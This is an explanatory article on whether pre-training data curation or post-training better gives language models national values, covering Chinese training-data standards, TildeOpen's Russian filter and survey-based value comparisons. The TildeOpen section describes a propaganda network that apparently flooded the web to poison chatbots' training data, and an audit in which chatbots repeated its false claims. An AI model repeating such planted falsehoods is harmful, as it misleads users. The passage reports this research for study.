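# Choosing pre-training data to give a language model national or cultural values, compared with post-training

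## Two stages at which a language model can be given values

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It gets its grammar, knowledge and leanings on moral and political questions from training, which adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. Some developers and governments want a model to hold the values of one nation or culture. Often they are building a national model, which is made or adapted to serve a single country or region, usually with public money.

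Developers can give a language model national or cultural values at two stages. They can choose the text the model first learns from (pre-training), or they can train the resulting model further on sample answers and on judgements of its answers (post-training). Researchers disagree about which works better and, to some extent, about what "better" should mean.

### From raw text to an assistant

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. Developers assemble a corpus, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Training looks for parameters θ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

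$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. If a document contains "the Indonesian host thanked the guest and put the wrapped present aside", the loss on "aside" is lower the more probability the model gave that word. The formula has no term for truth or for right and wrong. If most documents on a subject take one side, the model gets a lower loss by giving that side a higher probability.

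The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in detail six models from a university in the United Arab Emirates. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Other language models generated about ten trillion tokens of the project's pre-training data, so developers at this scale already produce a good part of their corpus themselves.

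The result is a base model, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) call a document generator in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Given a question, it may answer or continue with five more questions, as a web page might. It can also write like almost anyone whose text was in the corpus, so it has no single outlook.

Many developers now add midtraining, a late stage of the same next-token training on a smaller, better corpus. The largest K2 model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training.

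Continued pre-training is similar to this, but it starts from a model that has already been pre-trained, often by another organization. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project that took its own earlier models, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trained the smaller one on about 4 trillion more and the larger one on about 2 trillion more. For a country that cannot afford to pre-train a model from scratch, continued pre-training is the practical way to influence a model through its pre-training data.

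Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write requests together with the answers they want. Training still raises the log-probability of text, as in pre-training, but only for the answer, with the request as context. Preference optimization usually follows. Someone marks the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards it. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this through a second model that learns to score answers, while DPO (direct preference optimization) does not use one.

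Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch illustrates the ratio with an OpenAI model, giving $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Post-training has grown quickly since late 2024, though much of the growth was in training models to reason. The largest K2 model had supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, around 2% of the number used in pre-training, and most of its post-training was for skills such as search and tool use.

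### Values, and knowledge about values

The simplest thing to measure is a model's stance, meaning whether its answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on a contested question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions that call for judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from questions of fact, such as what the current immigration rate is. They sample five answers to each of 50 questions on a topic, have another model estimate the probability of each stance, and treat the averages as the tested model's value on that topic. Researchers can track these averages through training. The averages are less useful for telling why a model is neutral, because a considered middle position and a habit of avoiding the question look the same.

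A model's values also show in which of two good things it prioritizes when they conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) builds scenarios in which a model must choose between two legitimate principles. Two models might both endorse honesty and family loyalty, and differ only in which they put first. Counting a model's stances can miss this difference because similar answers can follow from different priorities, as *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) points out.

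Cultural values also include conduct, which may involve no opinion. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) studied taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying, and accepting the free ride is wrong even with warm thanks. A standard classifier rated about 84% of the answers from one open model, Llama 3, as polite, but only about 42% met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof.

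Knowledge of a culture differs from any of these. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) turned written profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 short scenarios. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the Indonesian norm is to leave it unopened for the time being. A model can have learned this norm without favouring it. It would then choose "set it aside" whenever the question mentions Indonesia, but recommend opening the gift at once when the question names no country.

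Their measurements suggest that this pattern is common. When given only the country, three open models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 76 to 87% of cases, but recommended it in only 58 to 75% when giving open-ended advice. When no country was given, their advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Even a model that always advised Indonesians by Indonesian custom would show only that it adapts well, not that it prefers that custom when it has a choice.

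A model's ignorance of a culture can also look like disagreement with its values. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from four leading models with survey ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ. A low score on a cultural benchmark may therefore mean that a model holds foreign values, or just that it has the facts wrong. More text about the country would be a sensible remedy only for factual errors.

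### What a curator can do to a corpus

Data curation covers five basic operations. Recent projects with a national or regional aim supply an example of each:

- Remove documents. For the Swiss models, Xu and colleagues excluded restrictively licensed material and pages whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even where the opt-out came after the collection.
- Upsample a kind of text, by repeating it or finding more of it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 1.27 trillion tokens of continued pre-training to build ability in Indian languages, with English kept in the mix.
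- Rewrite documents. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) tests whether restyled web text improves continued pre-training in Portuguese. *The Art of Asking* (2025) goes further into culture, with instructions to swap incidental foreign places, idioms and holidays for local ones, although it applies them to prompts and not to a corpus.
- Label documents. *MAPLE* (2026) puts the web address, country and continent in front of each news article, so that the model can connect a text with the place it came from.
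- Add synthetic documents. The team behind *Marco-MoE* (2026) had a Google model break cultural themes into finer topics, generated multiple-choice questions about regional cultures, and saw scores on local cultural knowledge rise.

These projects aimed for lawful data, language ability or local knowledge, and none of the examples shows a change in what a model favours. Commercial developers also curate their data. OpenAI, for example, filters the training data of its GPT-5.5 model to reduce personal information and harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. Curating for values would require little technical change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) curated data to influence how AI systems behave. They pre-trained otherwise similar models with text about AI removed, or with stories of well-behaved or badly behaved AI added. Their study concerns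 safety rather than nationality, but it is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on early curation for values.

### The case for each stage

The argument for instilling values during pre-training is that a model forms its concepts and associations then, over trillions of tokens, before post-training begins. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) suggest this is why users can so easily talk assistants out of their rules. They propose rewriting the corpus so that it teaches facts and values together from the first token. A model might learn forestry, for example, from a grandfather who also teaches care for the forest. Skills and values should then be hard to separate. By the same reasoning, a model that learned a nation's history, law and manners from inside its culture would not need post-training to respect them. The paper does not test this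 proposal. They acknowledge that the developer must settle on the values before training begins and that the finished model may adapt badly to other uses.

The argument for setting values in post-training is practical. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven scholars spend about a year writing and checking some 2,800 example answers grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. In blind comparisons on new questions, expert assessors preferred the model trained on these answers in 51% of judgements and the baseline in 14%. Standard tests showed no broad loss of ability. Each example shows a good answer to a particular question, so the team can target one topic, and can rewrite the examples and retrain the model if the scholars change their minds. Sencar and colleagues add that filtering trillions of tokens of pre-training data is hard,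 and that many developers start from a released model whose pre-training data they cannot obtain or change.

Both sides can cite evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that post-training merely brings it out. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis precise by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the model's parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong scores on some tasks.

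Advocates of early curation will read this as proof that post-training adds next to nothing, and advocates of post-training as proof that a very small intervention is enough. Critics of the hypothesis object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a great deal of further training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that getting the best performance from a model with only pre-training typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude, which is a substantial effect. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to values.

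### Six tests

"Deep", "cheap" and "precise" are loose words, and six tests make the two methods easier to compare.

The size of an effect is how far the model's answers move. Bhatia and colleagues measure it as the change in the probability of a stance between two points in training, so a rise in support from 0.40 to 0.55 is an effect of 0.15.

A precise method should change the intended value, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and extend the change to situations the training text did not cover. Tice and colleagues tested the last of these by holding back 1,503 questions and generating no documents for them. Preference data poses a particular risk to precision, because people may favour an answer for its clarity as much as for its values.

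The two stages can also be compared by how well the values persist through further training. Some researchers report that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pre-training behaviour, which they call elasticity. This would favour instilling values through pre-training data. But there is also evidence that fine-tuning can override what a model learned from earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional trading charter. The model followed the charter 90% of the time after neutral fine-tuning, but only 13% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead.

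Giving a language model values can make it worse at other work. Tice and colleagues report an average loss of no more than 4 percentage points across seven common benchmarks.

Ease of correction covers how much time and money it would take to change the model's values, and who could do it. Tice and colleagues trained models of modest size, and each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. Small models can cost far less. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained from scratch on a total budget of $5,000. Ease of correction conflicts with persistence, because a value that later training cannot shift is welcome while everyone agrees with it but becomes a serious problem once the developer or the country no longer does.

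Legitimacy depends on whether those who chose the values had the right to choose them, and for whom. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common answer, at 49%, though people meant different things by it, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Narrowing the question to one country does not make it easier. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations from their own country. Sencar and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by stating that their data express a defined framework, not the range of opinion among Muslims. A government that says its model holds the nation's values makes a larger claim and would need to show whose values it counted.

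## Rules and national models that select training text

China is the clearest case of a state that regulates training text for its values. Its basic rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also forbids them to generate content that incites subversion, splits the country or harms its image. The article mentions training data selection only in the next clause, on preventing discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other traits. Article 4 thus applied the political values to a service's output, and two national standards have since extended them to training text.

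### How a developer vets a corpus in China

The State Administration for Market Regulation published two standards on 25 April 2025, which took effect on 1 November. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) covers a whole AI service, from training data to users' complaints. *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (GB/T 45652-2025) covers only training data.

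GB/T marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies as a law would. The practical pressure to comply comes from filing, in which providers register a service with the authorities. Under National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document on which the first standard is based, providers were to assess themselves against its rules when filing and submit the report. The introduction to the final GB/T 45654 still lists filing as one of the standard's uses. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business, which are subject to the standards, helped write both, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

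Read together, the two standards describe this procedure:

1. Before collecting anything from a source, the developer inspects a random sample of it. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not collect from it.
2. After collection, the developer samples the source again and drops it if the share exceeds 5%.
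3. The developer combines sources. Every language and every type of data needs several, and a developer who uses foreign data has to mix it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, for which neither standard gives a figure.
4. The developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) and spot checks by people.
5. The developer tests the result. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

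"Foreign" here means anything from outside mainland China, so text from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao counts as foreign too.

An appendix to GB/T 45654 defines what counts as unclean, listing 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates the socialist core values, has eight entries: incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; and anything else the law prohibits. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. "Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 of the 31 risks, all but the two about reliability, so copyright infringement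 counts toward the 5% limit for a source, as political content does.

Many countries would put terrorism on such a list, but fewer would include harm to the national image, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as "false and harmful information". The list contains only offences. It doesn't mention patriotism or harmony, which are among the twelve official values, or describe text that would express them. A developer who follows the list will remove text but has no instruction to add any particular text.

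For step 4, a second appendix suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. At least 200 should cover each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and at least 100 should cover each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 keywords, and the developer chooses the rest. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks. GB/T 45652 adds that developers must build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language they use, so a machine-translated Chinese list would not be enough. Weekly updates make sense for a filter on users' questions, which GB/T 45654 also requires, but they do little for a model that has finished pre-training, because new keywords can only affect the next corpus.

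The sampling test in step 5 is good at measuring the overall rate of unclean items. With a pass mark of 96%, at most 160 of the 4,000 items may contain a listed risk. A corpus in which 3.5% of items are unclean would pass about 96 times in 100, and one with 4.5% only about 7 times in 100. The test is much weaker on any single subject. If one document in 100,000 discusses a forbidden event, a sample of 4,000 will most likely contain none, and a developer whose filter missed every such document could still pass. The software check doesn't help much here, since a developer who reuses the filter's keywords and classifiers will miss the same documents again.

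GB/T 45652 also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, a rule poorly suited to web text. It would allow at most 100 sources for all the Chinese text in a corpus, while a web crawl draws on millions of sites. A developer could comply by counting an entire crawl as one source. The 5% limit would then apply to the average across the crawl, so a website full of objectionable content could pass steps 1 and 2.

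### What changed between the drafts and the final standards

English-language accounts of these rules have had to rely partly on drafts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published its translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 in November 2025, when it had found no public copy of the final text. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies reproduces the May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 in its entry *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The two drafts and the technical document differ from the final standards in several ways.

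| Rule | 2024 texts | Final standards (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content per source | In the technical document and the draft of GB/T 45654; not in the draft of GB/T 45652 | In both |
| At least 10,000 keywords | Binding in the draft of GB/T 45652; for reference in the draft of GB/T 45654 | For reference in GB/T 45654; GB/T 45652 requires a keyword library but sets no size |
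| Samples of 4,000 items and 10% of the data, with pass marks of 96% and 98% | In both drafts | In both |
| At least 1% of the data from each source | In neither draft | In GB/T 45652 only |
| No training on information that China blocks online | In the technical document only | In neither |

The last row may matter most, because a ban on blocked information would have excluded much of the foreign web, including whole news sites, whatever their pages were about. Under the final standards, developers may use foreign text that passes the filters if they combine it with domestic text.

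### Stricter rules for post-training

Fine-tuning, as the standards use the term, covers most of post-training, and GB/T 45652 sets stricter rules for it than for pre-training. Pre-training data can pass with a few per cent of unclean items, but fine-tuning data, once filtered, must contain no known risk content. The standard also recommends a "value alignment" check to find and deal with anything in the fine-tuning data that is contrary to human values or ethics, and it requires developers to use data that conform to those values when aligning a model. It has no equivalent for pre-training. The drafters evidently wanted developers to filter out unwanted content from the pre-training corpus and leave instilling values to post-training. The standard describes the values for alignment as "human", which is vaguer than the political list that governs the filter.

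GB/T 45654 also sets tests for the finished model. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers also build two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95% of sampled questions from one set and no more than 5% from the other, which covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that always declined to discuss Chinese politics would therefore fail, and deleting documents from the training data does not teach a model to give acceptable answers. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety-labelled data, but experiments on Chinese models would be needed to show whether they in fact acquire their political answers in post-training.

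How closely companies follow these rules is uncertain. In its introduction to the translation of GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Neither standard requires developers to compare a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, so a company can comply in full without learning whether the filtering changed any of the model's values.

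### The rules on human-like AI services

China's most recent rules apply the political values directly to training text, but for a narrower group of products. Five government departments issued the rules jointly, and they took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer service, question answering, office assistants, teaching and research, unless these involve that kind of relationship.

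The draft, open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, unusually specified what datasets should contain. They had to conform to the socialist core values and reflect traditional Chinese culture, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The adopted text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), keeps only the first of these requirements. Article 11 requires data for pre-training and fine-tuning to come from lawful sources and to comply with the law and the socialist core values. Traditional culture is not mentioned anywhere in the measures. The closest provision is Article 6, which encourages companies to develop uses in "cultural dissemination", alongside companionship for the elderly and care for children.

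The deletion changes what a developer has to do. A developer can make a dataset conform to a list of prohibitions by removing documents, but making it reflect traditional culture would require adding or repeating some, and somebody would have to decide which traditions count and how much is enough. The measures include no reason for dropping the clause. A plausible one is that compliance would be hard to check, since the existing standards set a 5% limit for harmful content and nothing comparable for culture.

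The rest of Article 11 calls for providers to clean, label and diversify their data, guard against tampering, assess the safety of synthetic data and inspect everything regularly. It also lists adversarial training and negative sampling, which use bad or hostile examples to teach a model what to avoid. Article 8 bans output that violates the socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undercut the Communist Party's own.

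A provider must submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider handled its training data, and provincial authorities review the reports every year. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum fine at about $15,000, rising to $30,000 where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are small, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check a service's paperwork before listing it.

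In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares the draft with laws on AI companions in New York and California. The American laws treat AI companions as neutral tools, let users decide how close to get to them, and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Xin describes the Chinese approach as putting values into the design of the AI and placing the user's relationship with it within society's wider relationships and values. At least for training data, the comparison fits the draft better than the adopted text, which leaves out the only clause that called for culture to be put in.

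### TildeOpen and its filter for Russian text

A European project went further than the Chinese standards in one respect, by removing whole subjects from its Russian training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Latvian language-technology company Tilde. The model has 30 billion parameters, covers 34 European languages and was pre-trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, with money from the European Union and Latvia's recovery plan. Its main purpose is to serve languages such as Latvian and Estonian as well as it serves German. Filtering the Russian text was a side task, but it is the part of the project relevant to values.

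In the first of two stages, the team filtered by web address, removing documents in every language from sites on public and custom blacklists. Some of these sites belong to Russian state-controlled media that the European Union has banned since March 2022, and others to outlets that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with these bans as a legal duty, not an editorial choice. That description is fair for the sanctioned sites but doesn't cover the custom lists, which the team drew up itself.

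The Russian text that remained still contained strongly anti-Western material and propaganda against Ukraine. The team therefore sorted it by subject, using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method from 2003. The method treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. With 200 topics, the probability of finding word $w$ in document $d$ is

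$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{200} p(w \mid k)\, p(k \mid d)$$

where $p(w \mid k)$ is how common the word is in topic $k$, and $p(k \mid d)$ is how much of the document belongs to that topic. The computer finds both sets of numbers from the text alone. People then look at the most typical words of each topic and decide what it is about. The team removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents.

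The formula is based on words and topics, not on which side a writer takes. A Russian exile's criticism of the invasion of Ukraine uses much the same vocabulary as a defence of it, so both are likely to fall in the same cluster and be removed from the corpus. Much ordinary historical writing would likely be removed too. Bergmanis and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums.

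They give two reasons for treating Russian differently, one of which is deliberate manipulation. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Later investigations found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the responses repeated the network's false claims. The audit does not show where the chatbots got the claims. Many chatbots search the web while answering and could have found them there without having trained on them.

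Their other, stronger reason is Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 in effect bans anyone from publicly departing from the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects leans towards the official view because publishing other views is dangerous. A model trained on that text would learn the result of censorship as though it were the opinion of Russian speakers. On this argument, the filter removes a distortion that the state had already introduced.

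Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde applied their topic filter only to Russian text. They say that the other languages in the corpus come from media environments where people can and do express a range of views. This does not fully explain the choice. Turkish is one of the 34 languages, and the description is generous to Turkey. They also report that the propaganda network publishes in dozens of languages, yet they relied on blacklists alone for text in languages other than Russian. They believe that nobody had filtered a model's training text for state propaganda in this way before. That may be true of filtering by topic cluster and of filtering Russian material, but China's technical document had asked developers to filter political content from their corpora in February 2024. Both filters rest on a political judgement, and the Tilde team published its judgement and the reasons for it.

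The topic filter removed little text. The finished corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, just under 4% of the total. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out roughly 4 billion tokens, equal to 0.2% of what the model trained on.

### Giving small languages more weight

The larger change was to the corpus's balance of languages. Bergmanis and colleagues found only 9.8 billion tokens of usable Latvian, compared with 397 billion of English. They repeated the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times, which raised Latvian to 22.9 billion tokens and Estonian from 15.4 to 26.1 billion. They set a ceiling of 2.5 repetitions because a model becomes more likely to memorize a document that appears three or four times in its training data.

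Even with repetition, Russian still had more than three times as much text as Latvian, so the team also varied the mix during training. The model trained on roughly equal shares of each language for the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%. In between, the shares were closer to the languages' natural proportions, which let the team use most of the text available in the large languages.

TildeOpen performed well in language ability. Professional editors found fewer than one mistake per 100 words in its Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. On national school exams in their original languages, TildeOpen scored 66.6%, about four points above two other European models but below Gemma 2's 71.2%.

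The TildeOpen team did not measure the model's values. They did no political bias review or formal safety evaluation, and they warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They explain that the established bias tests are mostly in English and reflect American society ("Europeans are not Americans"), and that none covers Latvian, Lithuanian or most of the Slavic languages in the model. They also lacked the resources for ablations, which are comparison runs that leave out one ingredient at a time. Anyone can download TildeOpen and ask it about Crimea, but isolating the filter's effect would require comparing its answer with that of an otherwise identical model trained with the 5% of Russian documents that the filter removed. The team could have started with a pair of much smaller models, which would have taken little compute.

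### TAIDE and Apertus

Other national projects leave most of the work on values until after the main pre-training. Taiwan's government started TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine) in 2023. Its first developers took Llama, a family of downloadable models from the American company Meta, trained it further on text in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. As in Latvia, a much larger neighbour with a censored press produces most of the text in a shared language. Tilde could remove part of that text before training, but TAIDE's developers had to build on a model that Meta had already trained on an unpublished corpus. TAIDE combines continued pre-training with fine-tuning, so it is not a pure example of post-training.

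The Swiss developers of the first Apertus models, released in 2025, built their pre-training corpus from scratch and curated it mainly for lawful and respectful use of data. Although they had full control of this text, they chose to express Swiss values in post-training. They wrote a charter of principles that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. During preference optimization, another model scored candidate answers on contested subjects by how well they followed the charter. The charter is also short enough for a citizen to read, unlike a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

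### What a government pays for, and what it controls

A government that wants a language model to reflect its values can buy access to a commercial model, adapt an open one, or train one from scratch. Each option costs more than the one before it and lets the government influence an earlier stage of training.

| Route | What the government chooses | What it has to accept | Scale of recent examples |
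|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | Instructions to the model, sometimes limited fine-tuning | The corpus, the post-training and the seller's later changes | No training; a fee for use |
| Post-train an open model | Example answers and preferences | The whole corpus | About 2,800 expert-written answers in the project on Islamic ethics |
| Continue pre-training | Added text as well | The original corpus | 1.27 trillion tokens for the Indian model |
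| Pre-train from scratch | The whole corpus | The limits of the text that exists | 2 trillion tokens for TildeOpen; 15 trillion for Apertus |

TildeOpen's pre-training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on 768 AMD processors of LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $3 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts. The pre-training used about 75 times as many GPU-hours as each run in the controlled experiments on AI behaviour by Tice and colleagues, though the chips differ. Still, TildeOpen used a modest amount of computation for a national model. By a common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The larger of the first Apertus models, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, needed about 17 times as many.

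The same project shows how much less compute later training takes. To test TildeOpen as a translator, Bergmanis and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 462 million tokens. This took 100 updates of the model's parameters, compared with more than 400,000 updates of the same size in pre-training. Changing a model's values might take more or less training than fine-tuning it for translation. Even so, a team that disliked the result could repeat fine-tuning on this scale thousands of times with the compute needed for one new pre-training run.

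Building a model from scratch also gives less control over the training text than one might expect for the price. Tilde used large public datasets that other groups had collected and filtered instead of crawling the web itself, and it relied on those groups to have respected copyright. A country with little text of its own has to fill most of its corpus with text from elsewhere. Even after repetition, Latvian made up just over 1% of the training tokens for Latvia's model.

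A government that buys or adapts a model runs a different risk, because it depends on other organisations' decisions. A seller can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time. A downloaded model does not change, but its successor may have a different licence or training corpus, and the national project must then redo its work on the new version. The repeated work is mostly computing, since a government that owns its example answers, charter or collection of national texts can reuse them.

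## How closely models match the values of a country

If national training text or national post-training works, a model built in China should match Chinese people's answers to questions about values more closely than a model built in the United States does. Researchers have tested this by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give people. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict comes from their measurement methods.

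### Surveys, dimensions and debates

The World Values Survey polls adults in more than 100 societies. Its seventh wave has 290 questions, many of them moral, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's answers to each question. They can also place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which condenses ten survey questions into two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

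The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede took a different route. From surveys of IBM employees around 1970 he derived a few "dimensions" on which national cultures differ. There are now six, and his current questionnaire measures them with 24 questions. The formula for individualism is

$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C$$

where each $m$ is a group's average answer to one question, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little). The questions ask about job security ($m_{04}$), time for personal life ($m_{01}$), a job that family and friends respect ($m_{09}$) and interesting work ($m_{06}$). A group that cares more about free time than about job security therefore scores as more individualist. The constant $C$ shifts all the scores so that they centre on 50.

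A third method uses statements from real debates. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". Four language models rated, from −2 to +2, what agreeing with each statement implies on Hofstede's dimensions, and people checked a sample of the ratings. A tested model's score is the average over the statements it accepts or rejects.

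### A distance worked through

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, 50 times each. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the gaps between their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. The table shows this calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, using Hofstede's published country scores in round numbers.

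| Dimension (meaning of a high score) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | US | China | Gap to US | Gap to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (accepts unequal power) | 40.10 | 40 | 80 | 0.10 | 39.90 |
| Individualism | 103.55 | 91 | 20 | 12.55 | 83.55 |
| Achievement, formerly "masculinity" (competition, distinct gender roles) | 43.35 | 62 | 66 | 18.65 | 22.65 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 43.65 | 46 | 30 | 2.35 | 13.65 |
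| Long-term orientation | 39.00 | 26 | 87 | 13.00 | 48.00 |
| Indulgence (free enjoyment of life) | 73.25 | 68 | 24 | 5.25 | 49.25 |
| Total | | | | 51.90 | 257.00 |

Luther and Brown report that the model's total distance is 52.13 from the United States and 257.74 from China, or about five times as far from China.

The individualism scores behind this result are out of date. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that now publishes Hofstede's figures, revised them in October 2023, and the United States' score dropped sharply (*Frequently asked questions*). *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) summarizes a study of 102 countries, which found that the old data scored English-speaking Western countries 27 points too high on individualism and East Asia 22 points too low. If the two countries' scores were corrected by those amounts, DeepSeek-V3.1 would still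 be much nearer the United States, at a distance of about 79 compared with about 235.

The scores are also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the average answer to one of the four individualism questions moves by one point, the score moves by 35, which is two thirds of this model's whole distance from the United States. Luther and Brown also set each constant so that the midpoint of their own models' scores was 50, so a model's score depends partly on which other models they tested. Their companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), used a different set of models and 20 rounds of the questionnaire. It found a distance from the United States of 76 instead of 52 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 69 instead of 98 for the older DeepSeek-V3.

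In a 2013 article on misuse of his questionnaire, Hofstede objected to comparisons of this kind, warning that new groups of respondents cannot be expected to reproduce his published country scores. The differences between countries usually do recur, provided that the people surveyed in each country are alike in everything except nationality. Hofstede's scores came from IBM employees, and a language model cannot be matched to them in this way.

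### Conflicting results on Chinese models

When the prompt named no nationality, five of the eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine* were nearest to the United States among six countries. The two DeepSeek models were further from China than any of the other models, all of which came from American or French companies. But two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, were nearest to Iran. They probably did not learn Iranian values, because five of Iran's six scores lie between 40 and 59, so a model that is average for the group will be near Iran whatever text it learned from.

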